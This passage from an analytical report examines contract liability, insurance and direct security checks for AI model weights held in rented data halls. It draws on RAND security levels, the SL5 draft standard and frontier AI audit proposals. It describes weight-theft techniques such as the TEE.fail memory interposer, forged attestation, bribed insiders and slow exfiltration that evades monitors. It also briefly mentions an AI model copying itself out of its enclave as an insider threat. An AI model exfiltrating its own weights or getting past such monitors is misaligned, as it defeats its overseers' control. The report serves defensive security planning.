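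Two burglary cases show roughly what counts as gross negligence in New York. In *Colnaghi v. Jewelers Protection Services* (1993), thieves entered an art gallery through a skylight that the alarm company had failed to wire. The state's highest court held that this was not gross negligence. In *Abacus Federal Savings Bank v. ADT* (2012), a bank alleged that two security companies had known for weeks or months that the bank's alarm equipment was malfunctioning and had done nothing. The same court held that this allegation, if proved, was serious enough to be gross negligence. By analogy, a provider that overlooked a weak door would probably keep its liability cap under the OpenAI terms, while one that ignored a month of alarms from that door might lose it.

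An explicit exception for gross negligence matters more when the liability cap is large. New York's public policy prevents a company from using a contract to escape all but nominal liability for gross negligence, but in 2020 the state's highest court confirmed that this rule doesn't override terms that leave the customer a substantial remedy. A court might therefore enforce a $900 million cap against a grossly negligent provider unless the contract made an exception. OpenAI's agreement includes such an exception, but the public text of Meta's doesn't.

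The OpenAI agreement lifts the cap for wilful misconduct by CoreWeave or "any subcontractor", but CoreWeave could argue that a technician who took a bribe to steal acted for himself and not for his employer. The developer should extend the exception to misconduct by anyone whom the provider or its subcontractors let into the data hall.

Delta Air Lines is trying several ways around a liability cap in its dispute with the security company CrowdStrike. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. According to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026), Delta said it lost about $500 million and canceled more than 7,000 flights. CrowdStrike's lawyers have argued that the contract limits its liability to less than $10 million. According to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* disclosure, Delta alleged not only breach of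 contract but also gross negligence, fraud by omission, computer trespass and a product defect. These additional claims rest on duties outside the contract, so they may help a customer avoid its liability cap.

In May 2025, a Georgia judge let most of Delta's case proceed, ruling only that Delta's allegations, if true, could support its claims. The case was still pending in January 2026, and no final ruling appears to have followed by December. CrowdStrike and Microsoft say Delta turned down their offers of help, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*. If they prove this, they could argue that Delta caused part of its own loss. A developer that waited a week to replace its keys after a warning would face the same argument.

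Clorox's lawsuit against the outsourcing company Cognizant is closer to a theft of model weights, because it involves an intruder. Clorox sued in California in July 2025 over a 2023 cyberattack that it says cost about $380 million. It alleges that a hacker phoned the help desk Cognizant ran for it and got passwords reset without proving his identity, and it claims gross negligence as well as breach of contract. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow help-desk service and was responsible for its own cybersecurity. No judgment or settlement appears to have been made public by December 2026.

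Clorox's complaint quotes what it says are recordings of the calls. As evidence for a claim of its own, the developer in the invented deal would want comparable records from the door cameras and the management network, and a contract that requires the provider to keep them.

OpenAI would gain less than Delta by suing outside the contract, because the cap in OpenAI's contract applies to every legal theory, including negligence. To recover more than the cap, OpenAI would still have to prove that one of the listed exceptions applies.

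### When a government is the thief

A force majeure clause excuses a company from a duty that an outside event prevented it from performing. CoreWeave's clause with OpenAI lists an "act of war" and "government actions or restrictions" among the events. CoreWeave can rely on the clause only if it couldn't reasonably have worked around the event and its own negligence didn't cause the failure.

Peacetime spying is not ordinarily an act of war. The phrase "government actions" is more ambiguous. Because it appears next to "restrictions", it probably means embargoes, seizures and official orders, but a provider's lawyer could argue that a break-in by an intelligence agency also counts. CoreWeave's clause with Meta protects only CoreWeave. It lists acts of government, acts of terror and denial-of-service attacks. It doesn't expressly mention negligence, although the event has to be beyond CoreWeave's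 reasonable control.

A force majeure clause matters less if the contract lists specific controls. If the contract requires technicians to work in pairs and a foreign agency bribes one who was working alone, the bribe didn't prevent the provider from sending a second person. If the provider carried out every listed control, it broke no promise and doesn't need the clause. The clause is more useful to a provider that promised a result, such as that no drive will leave the hall intact.

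A provider that relied on the clause would also have to prove who was responsible. Identifying a state attacker usually takes much longer than the 24 hours CoreWeave has to notify OpenAI of such an event. The United States publicly blamed Russia's military for NotPetya, a destructive computer worm, in February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack. Some of the evidence may be classified, so neither company could show it to a court. The developer can avoid the dispute by agreeing with the provider that a theft of weights is never force majeure, whoever commits it.

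### What insurance would pay

NotPetya also changed how insurers treat state attacks. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies, and insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021. An appeals court agreed in May 2023, holding that the exclusion applied only if military action was involved. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case.

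In August 2022, Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, told its members to change stand-alone cyber policies that began or renewed from March 31, 2023. The policies must exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities, and must set out how the insurer and policyholder will attribute an attack. They must also exclude losses from war unless a separate clause already does.

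A spy who secretly copied a weights file wouldn't stop a country from functioning, so many of these exclusions probably wouldn't apply. The phrase "security capabilities" is riskier for the developer, because if officials announced that the theft had weakened national defence, the insurer could quote them to argue that the exclusion applies. Some policies exclude all state cyber operations. The developer should check whether its policy defines such an operation to include copying information, whose attribution counts, and whether the insurer may delay payment while governments investigate.

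A developer could therefore weaken its own insurance claim by publicly blaming a foreign state. Its security team may want to name the attacker to warn others, so the company should decide in advance who checks such statements against the policy.

Even without a war exclusion, an ordinary cyber policy would probably not pay for stolen weights. These policies typically cover investigators, lawyers, notices to the public, the restoration of damaged data, income lost while systems are down, and claims by third parties. They commonly exclude the lost value of trade secrets. The cover for lost income wouldn't help either if the theft left the original file in place and didn't interrupt the developer's business, as might happen.

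Some insurers sell specialised policies for intellectual property, including trade secrets, sometimes at a value agreed in advance. The cover available may fall far short of $1 billion. An insurer would also want evidence that the developer had protected the secret, which audit reports and inspection findings could help provide. The policy has to cover theft from an outside provider's computers, which cyber policies often treat separately and with lower limits.

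The provider's liability insurance is a second possible source of money. Neither CoreWeave agreement requires such insurance in its public text. A single policy may cover claims from all of the provider's customers, so a $500 million limit shared equally among ten victims would pay each $50 million. Under many policies, the cost of defending claims also reduces the limit. The developer could ask for a policy reserved for its own contract.

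A customer may not be able to recover the same loss through both insurance and a damages claim. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that United Airlines' insurer has refused to cover the airline's losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, telling a federal court that third parties have already fully compensated the airline. An insurer that pays usually takes over the customer's right to sue the provider, so the developer should show its insurer any liability cap before signing the hosting contract.

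### Expected recovery in the invented deal

Suppose the invented contract has a security cap of $900 million, or 18 months' rent, and excludes lost profit. A theft costs the developer $1 billion directly and $5 billion in lost profit. The provider could pay $400 million, including insurance, after its secured lenders had taken their share. The developer has a 50% chance of proving both breach and causation.

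If the claim succeeds, the developer receives the smallest of the recoverable loss, the cap and the amount the provider can pay:

expected recovery = chance of success × min(recoverable loss, cap, ability to pay).

That gives 50% of $400 million, or $200 million, about 3% of the $6 billion loss. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Payment if the claim succeeds | Expected recovery | Share of the $6 billion loss |
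|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400 million | $200 million | 3.3% |
| Chance of success rises to 80% | $400 million | $320 million | 5.3% |
| Chance of success falls to 20% | $400 million | $80 million | 1.3% |
| No cap | $400 million | $200 million | 3.3% |
| Cap falls to $100 million | $100 million | $50 million | 0.8% |
| Lost profit becomes recoverable | $400 million | $200 million | 3.3% |
| Developer can prove only $300 million of direct loss | $300 million | $150 million | 2.5% |
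| Provider can pay $2 billion | $900 million | $450 million | 7.5% |

Removing the cap or allowing recovery of lost profit makes no difference here, but both would matter if the provider could pay a larger claim. If it could pay $6 billion, had no cap and owed lost profit, the expected recovery would be $3 billion. The dispute over labels in the OpenAI agreement therefore matters most when the provider can pay a large claim.

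The developer could collect more of the award by deducting it from the rent. If a court awarded $900 million with two years of the deal left, the developer would still owe $1.2 billion in rent and could recover the award even if the provider had little cash. Both CoreWeave agreements ban such offsets. Lenders who finance the machines rely on the rent, so they would resist any exception to a ban like this, even one limited to final court awards. Bankruptcy law could also restrict the deduction.

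A bank guarantee, in which the bank pays if the provider can't, would be simpler. A $500 million guarantee would raise the collectable amount to $900 million and the expected recovery by $250 million. With a 1% annual chance of theft, that is worth $2.5 million a year. If the bank charged 1% of the guaranteed sum each year, the guarantee would cost $5 million a year, twice what it is worth.

The extra guards priced earlier would cost $3.6 million a year and save the developer an average of $30 million a year, including lost profit. The developer should negotiate a sensible cap, but it would get much more for its money by preventing the theft.

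### How high the cap should be

The main argument for a high cap is deterrence, because a provider that bears little of the loss has little reason to hire the extra guards. In the invented deal, the provider would expect to pay $200 million for each theft, so halving the 1% annual risk would save it $1 million a year, but the guards would cost $3 million.

If the provider could pay the full $900 million, halving the risk would still save it only $2.25 million. The guards would save the provider more than they cost once the developer's chance of proving its case rose above 67%. Good logs therefore help the developer prove its claim and also give the provider more reason to reduce the risk. If there were no cap and the provider had the money to pay a $6 billion award, halving the risk would save it $15 million a year, and it would hire the guards.

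Providers answer that the rent doesn't cover such a risk. At a 20% markup over costs, the provider in the invented deal earns $100 million a year, or $500 million over five years, so a single $900 million award would exceed its entire profit. One firmware flaw could also expose many customers at once. Ten customers with the same cap could claim $9 billion in total, and a bankrupt provider would pay each of them little and might stop running their machines.

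There is a strong argument against unlimited liability, because a careful provider would refuse it or charge heavily for it, while a subsidiary with few assets could accept it with little to lose. But that argument doesn't justify a cap of a few million dollars on a $3 billion contract. A reasonable cap would be close to what the provider and its insurers could pay, with exceptions for deliberate theft and for cases where managers ignored warnings.

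Providers can also argue that they have their reputations to protect. CrowdStrike's shares fell 32% in the 11 days after the outage, erasing $25 billion of market value, according to Reuters. That is 50 times the loss Delta reported. But the theft of a file is much less visible to the public than that outage was, and a confidentiality clause may keep the provider's name out of the news.

Both sides' arguments leave out harm to the public. If criminals used the stolen model to shut down a hospital, the patients would have no contract with the developer or the provider. They might sue for negligence, but people outside a contract often struggle to recover such losses. A federal judge dismissed airline passengers' suit against CrowdStrike over the 2024 outage because a law deregulating airlines blocked their claims, and the passengers have appealed. That law wouldn't affect hospital patients,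 but they would still have to show that the provider owed them a duty and that its lapse caused their injuries. The $6 billion in the invented deal includes none of this harm, so a cap that both companies consider fair could still give the provider too little reason to protect everyone else.

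## Verifying security directly against state-level attackers

A lawsuit would recover only about 3% of the loss in the invented deal, so the developer needs to know whether the data hall would stop a capable thief. A state-level attacker is the hardest to stop because it has a government's money, staff, patience and legal or physical access. The provider's documents can't establish whether the hall would stop such an attacker, so the developer has to check some things itself.

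### Certificates beside RAND's levels

SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and FedRAMP don't use RAND's security levels, so comparing them with those levels takes judgement. In the table, "inferred" marks a conclusion drawn from what a framework requires or omits. The other entries come from the frameworks, RAND or the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues.

| | Attacker assumed | Physical attack | Insiders | Supply chain | Adversarial testing |
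|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | None | Entry controls that the company designs | Access approvals and removals; trusts approved staff (inferred) | Can leave out the landlord | Optional (inferred) |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Whoever the organization's own risk assessment identifies | 14 reference controls, any of which it can exclude with a reason | 8 reference controls on people; it can retain the remaining risk | Reference controls on suppliers | Optional (inferred) |
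| FedRAMP High | None; the level measures harm | Entry records compared with computer logs; tamper protection | Screening, but no two-person approval | Supplier reviews and component inspection | Penetration tests and red-team exercises |
| RAND SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Theft by someone with a badge (inferred) | Some are hostile | The whole chain, including air conditioners | Testers who imitate the expected attacker |
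| SL5 draft | Top-priority state operations | Shielded racks and tamper-resistant accelerators | Two vetted people always present | X-ray and electrical inspection of parts | Tests of data theft; no red-team specification yet (inferred) |

A clean SOC 2 report or ISO certificate probably covers SL1 and a good part of SL2. FedRAMP High reaches some way into SL3 but is weakest against insiders. None of the three supports a claim of SL4. A provider's security might be much stronger than these documents require, but the documents wouldn't show it.

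AI developers may not be far ahead of their providers. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4. The speaker noted that this assessment does not appear in any public source.

### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its technical track has about 100 people from AI companies, governments and data center operators. The task force released version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026.

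The draft assumes an attack by about 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public research. They can spend several years and up to $1 billion, and they can use access their government has built up over decades. The weights in the invented deal cost $1 billion to produce. A government might still pay that much to steal them if it also wanted to learn how to build the next model or to stop a rival from using this one.

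Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard as an overlay on SP 800-53, the catalogue FedRAMP uses. An overlay keeps the original controls, fills in some of their blanks and adds guidance. The draft extends SC-7(10), the control against data theft, by requiring that hardware limit how fast data can leave, so that a thief can't take the weights in a useful time even if nobody notices the attempt.

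That limit applies at the boundary of a "weight enclave", an isolated group of machines that can read the weights. Each enclave stays within one building and runs only tested and signed code. Engineers can't log in and experiment there. The enclave sits inside a larger network with no connection to the outside world, and transfers too big for the speed limit have to travel on encrypted drives.

For the developer in the invented deal, making the 1-terabyte file take a year to copy would mean limiting outgoing data to 254 kilobits per second. At four bytes per token, that is about 7,900 tokens of text a second, or 40 for each of the 200 copies of the model on the cluster. One copy normally answers many users at once, so this limit would cripple a public service. It also wouldn't guarantee a year, because a thief who could shrink the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality,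 would need only three months.

The SL5 draft accepts this because it is mainly for developers that use their best model internally to automate AI research. RAND's 2024 report instead assumed that leading models have to be available online. A developer that sells access to its model can apply parts of the draft to its rented hall, but can't follow the whole draft and keep that model connected to its customers.

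The physical requirements come largely from American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Doors work in pairs so that nobody can slip in behind someone else, and wireless devices are banned. Racks in the enclave need shielding that cuts radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, because a skilled attacker can reconstruct information from the signals that electronics emit. Only people in the highest of five vetting levels may enter without an escort, and they must enter with a partner. Everyone else, including a vendor's technician, needs a constant escort.

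A provider can't add most of this to a finished building at short notice. Thiergart and colleagues chose these requirements for the first version because they take years to plan, and left the many other controls SL5 needs for later versions. The draft also treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but has no measures specific to that threat yet.

Some basic questions remain open. The task force doesn't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without a government's help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state. It hasn't set a figure for the speed limit. It also asks whether its method of approving buildings works, since the draft lets an organization's chief security officer certify that its facility complies. That would give a customer less independent assurance than a SOC 2 report does.

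According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practices don't reach SL5, and on the present path developers will probably automate AI research before security reaches that level. No provider can therefore offer the developer in the invented deal an SL5 hall today, but the developer can still find out how far its own hall falls short.

### Direct checks

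The developer has seven main ways to collect evidence that doesn't pass through the provider's auditor.

| Check | What it can prove | What it still trusts | Permission it needs in the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | A genuine chip started with approved firmware | The manufacturer, its keys and its firmware | Signed reports from every machine, and notice of firmware changes |
| Confidential computing | The host's software can't read protected memory | The chip's design, and everyone who can touch the hardware | Suitable machines with the feature switched on |
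| Developer-controlled host software | The developer's own system runs on the machine | The firmware underneath and the management network | Control over the operating system, firmware updates and remote consoles |
| Egress measurement | How much data left through the metered links | The list of links, and the meter | The developer's own meters on every link |
| Hardware inspection | The inspected machines match a reference | The reference, and all the machines nobody opened | Opening machines, removing parts and destroying samples |
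| Resident staff | What people do on each shift | The residents | Permanent badges, entry to the landlord's rooms and power to stop work |
| Independent red-teaming | At least one way in, if the testers find one | The testers' skill and freedom | Written consent from the provider and landlord |

### Remote attestation

An accelerator can report on its own firmware in a way that the provider can't easily fake. Despite the name, this has nothing to do with an accountant's attestation report. It works roughly as follows:

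1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it computes a short fingerprint of its firmware and stores it where later software can't change it.
3. The developer's computer, called the verifier, sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number with its secret key.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate, confirms that the random number is the one it just sent, and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved firmware.
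6. If everything matches, the developer's key service releases the key to the weights.

The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old report. The developer should run the verifier itself, because if the provider runs it and passes on the result, the developer again has to trust the provider.

Attestation can cover every machine at every restart, unlike an auditor's sample of 25. But approved firmware can have flaws, and the signature doesn't reveal where the chip is or whether someone has attached equipment to it. The developer should record each chip's identity when the machine is installed and refuse reports from any other chip, even a genuine one. Otherwise a thief could set up an identical machine elsewhere and ask for the key.

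### Confidential computing and its physical limits

Attestation is most useful with confidential computing, which shields memory from the host's administrator. *AI Security Priorities* reports that Microsoft and OpenAI are working on such systems for running models on Azure, and that Amazon and Anthropic are doing the same on AWS. If they succeed, an engineer who took over a server's operating system would still not get the weights.

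The protection is much weaker against an attacker with physical access to the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial suppliers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to stop. In NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation also depends on a protected area in the server's main processor, so a failure there can expose the accelerator.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated this with an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and recorded the encrypted traffic. The processor encrypted the same value at the same address identically each time, so they could work out secrets from the patterns. They recovered keys from Intel machines, which let them forge attestation reports, and showed how the attack could also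 undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing. Intel and AMD replied that their products weren't meant to withstand physical attacks.

To forge an attestation report, an attacker needs to open a server and control its software. That would be hard for a stranger, but technicians in a rented hall open servers as part of their job. A forged report is worse than a missing one, because the developer's key service would trust it and release the key. External key custody therefore still depends on locks and guards, even though it seems to make them less important.

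*AI Security Priorities* proposes a more radical design, a "secure weight module" that would store the weights and do all the computation inside one tamper-resistant device. Its only outside connection would be a narrow interface for questions and answers. The complete module is probably several years away. Even then, a rival could send it many questions and train a copycat model on the answers.

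### Software, network and hardware

On bare metal, the developer can partly verify security by installing its own operating system and having each machine prove at startup that it loaded the right one. The developer then has to trust much less of the provider's software, but it still has to trust the firmware that starts first and the management network that can replace that firmware. It should therefore require its approval for each firmware update and keep remote consoles switched off until a repair requires one.

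Measuring outgoing data, or egress, relies on the weights being large. Monitoring for unusual transfers would catch someone copying them quickly, but it would miss a theft spread over weeks. If the cluster normally sends out 10 terabytes a day, copying a 1-terabyte file over 30 days would increase the traffic by only a third of 1%. A fixed limit on each link is harder to get around, provided that the developer owns the meter and it also covers the management network. Neither method detects the physical removal of a drive.

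Hardware inspection looks for parts that shouldn't be there. The SL5 draft calls for X-ray examination, material analysis and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterwards. It also requires organizations to test a sample of accelerators, for example by trying to load unsigned firmware. But if one of the cluster's 4,000 servers had a hidden implant, inspecting 200 would find it only 5% of the time. An inspector might also miss a change made inside the chip at the factory, even when examining the right server.

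### Resident staff and red teams

The American nuclear regulator keeps at least two inspectors at every operating reactor site, and *AI Security Priorities* suggests this as a model for continuous security assessment. A developer could similarly station its own employees where it rents compute. Keeping two people in the hypothetical hall at all hours would take about ten staff. At $250,000 each, they would cost $2.5 million a year, or 0.4% of the rent.

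Residents can notice things a badge log doesn't record, such as a second technician looking at his phone while the first one works. They also get to know the people they watch, so the developer should rotate the residents. They shouldn't have access to the weights, because that would add ten more insiders to the hall.

A red team, a group hired to attack the system as a real adversary would, tests whether all these measures work together. According to *AI Security Priorities*, commercial teams can generally imitate criminals and some state-sponsored groups, but none can fully imitate the strongest states. It recommends partly compensating for this by giving testers a head start, such as an employee's password, detailed plans of the system, entry to the building, or access that simulates exploiting an unknown software flaw.

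If the testers get the file out, they have found a real weakness, but a failed attempt shows only that one team failed within one budget and one set of rules. Companies often limit both so tightly that the exercise does nothing but reassure them, so the developer should ask what the testers weren't allowed to try before relying on a clean result. A government team that knows how foreign agencies operate might do better, but few developers can order a test from one.

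### Whether the provider would defend better alone

There are good reasons to rely on the provider instead of these checks. A large cloud company has more security engineers than most AI developers, sees attacks on thousands of customers, and may design its own servers and firmware. A developer that insisted on its own arrangements could easily end up with worse security. Pooled audits are also cheaper and less intrusive than seven private checks for each tenant.

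Every check creates something new to attack, too. A meter on the network, for example, is another device with firmware.

But this is a reason to choose checks carefully rather than go back to relying on documents alone. An audit report describes a sample from the past, and an honest provider can be wrong about its own data hall. If a bribed manager has altered the access records, the provider's executives will sign an assertion in good faith based on false records, and its auditor may sample from those records. The developer's checks can fail in the same way if they depend on the same source.

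Independence between the checks therefore matters more than their number. Suppose attestation, an egress meter and resident staff each had a 50% chance of revealing a particular theft. If they failed independently, at least one would reveal it 87.5% of the time. If all three relied on records from a management network that the thief controlled, the thief might defeat them all at once. The developer should have resident staff report directly to it, send attestation reports to its own verifier and own the egress meter.

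The cost is modest for a deal of this size. Given a 1% annual chance of losing $6 billion, a programme that cost $10 million a year in total would have to prevent one theft in six to pay for itself. Nobody knows whether 1% is right for a state-level attacker. For a small developer that rents a few machines, a large provider's standard protections would usually be the better buy.

### What developers promise

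AI developers also make public promises about securing their weights, mostly in their policies on dangerous AI capabilities. A developer that rents its computers can keep such a promise only if the provider helps protect the weights.

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 security standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It described more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on the speed of outgoing data, but did not claim that these would stop the most sophisticated states. The policy behind the standard required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the criteria in a partner's environment, which is the most direct promise about rented computers among the four companies. Under the policy, Anthropic also expected expert red teams to run independent tests. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version may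 not keep these terms.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for outside auditors to validate security controls regularly and for public summaries of the findings. OpenAI has also asked the industry for accelerators with built-in trusted computing, but the request doesn't commit OpenAI to using them by any date.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* is unusual in tying its recommendations to RAND's scale. The September 2025 version recommends protection at about SL4 for models that could automate AI research. According to *AI Security Priorities*, the framework also specifies confidential computing for the highest-risk models. Google runs its models mainly in its own data centers, so fewer outside companies would have to meet these recommendations.

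Meta promised the least. Its February 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* promises to protect the company's most dangerous models from theft only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". A company could cite that qualification to excuse almost any security gap, including one in a data hall it rents from CoreWeave.

These policies set goals for the developer's models and security programme, but an outsider can't learn from them which rented buildings meet the goals or who has checked. OpenAI's audit summaries come closest to providing this information, but a public summary is unlikely to name a data hall or describe its weaknesses, and there are good security reasons to omit both.

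### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. That wording covers rented data halls as well as owned ones. The Act doesn't prescribe particular controls, but the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to comply.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer should state which attackers it intends to stop, including outsiders and insiders. For unreleased weights, the chapter lists measures such as a register of every device and location that stores them, strong encryption, control of physical access and, where appropriate, confidential computing with attestation. The register would be useful in any chain of custody, because a developer that keeps one has to know which data halls hold its weights and needs its provider to report when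 a drive moves.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code, and Meta declined. Signatories can use other measures that achieve the same aims, and much of what they report goes to the European Commission's AI Office instead of the public. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It could therefore serve as an outside check, though it reaches the compute provider only through the developer.

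California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and how they use outside assessors. It doesn't require an independent audit, so a developer could comply by accurately describing a programme that nobody outside the company had tested.

### Levels of assurance for audits of developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits that would test such claims using confidential information. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be, not how secure the company is. At AAL-4, an auditor could conclude with near certainty that a developer's security is poor.

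| Level | Length | Rough cost | What could still escape the auditor | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment | Now |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Hidden systems and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception using compromised monitoring or hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
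| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that even experts don't know | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are rough estimates, and the later dates were forecasts from January 2026 that assumed heavy investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

At the two lower levels, the auditor assumes that the company isn't deliberately deceiving it, which is also a weakness of SOC 2. At AAL-4 the auditor drops that assumption. Several independent teams would use hardware attestation, inspect buildings at short notice, destroy sample chips to look for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. This would combine most of the direct checks in one audit, which Brundage and colleagues compare to verifying an arms control treaty.

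They also want audit findings to lapse when the facts behind them change. A provider's letter stating that nothing important has happened since December would no longer be enough if monitoring showed new firmware in March.

These audits would examine the developer, but the provider holds some of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company can protect its public service well while leaving its stored weights exposed, and that access to the computing hardware may be the weak link. An auditor who can't enter the rented data hall can't rule out either weakness. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. The developer in the invented deal should therefore get the provider's agreement to admit the developer's own auditors, because a refusal by the provider could otherwise hurt the developer's audit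 result.

### The missing methods

Even an auditor with full access would have no settled way to test a claim such as "this hall meets SL4". *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, finds that companies and regulators have no practical way to verify compliance with the existing frameworks, including RAND's levels. Experts don't agree on what to test, and there are no reliable tools for many AI-specific attacks. Nobody has established whether two assessors would reach the same verdict on one company, or whether companies that score well have fewer thefts.

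A developer should be wary of any firm that offers to certify a data hall at SL3 or above, because the firm will have invented much of the test. Its work may still be useful.

The agenda's authors disclose a commercial interest in this conclusion. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and security audits to AI developers, and two of those three are co-founders with equity. Irregular also helped design the research method. The authors disclose that several recommendations, including those on audits and red-teaming, could expand Irregular's market. Another author co-founded a start-up that sells tools for supervising AI agents. RAND had independent reviewers examine the paper with these interests in mind.

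That review deals with part of the problem, but an independent second opinion is harder to find. One of the Irregular founders co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on the security levels, and the other contributed to the SL5 draft. *Frontier AI Auditing* has contributors from organizations that already assess AI companies or might be hired to do so. This overlap is natural in a small field and doesn't make the conclusions wrong. Anyone who disputes the claim that methods are missing could also disprove it by producing one that works.

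These interests matter more when the people who have them also recommend how much testing a developer should buy. The developer can ask each firm to describe its test in writing and have a competitor criticise it. The developer can also pay the agreed fee whether or not the testers get in.
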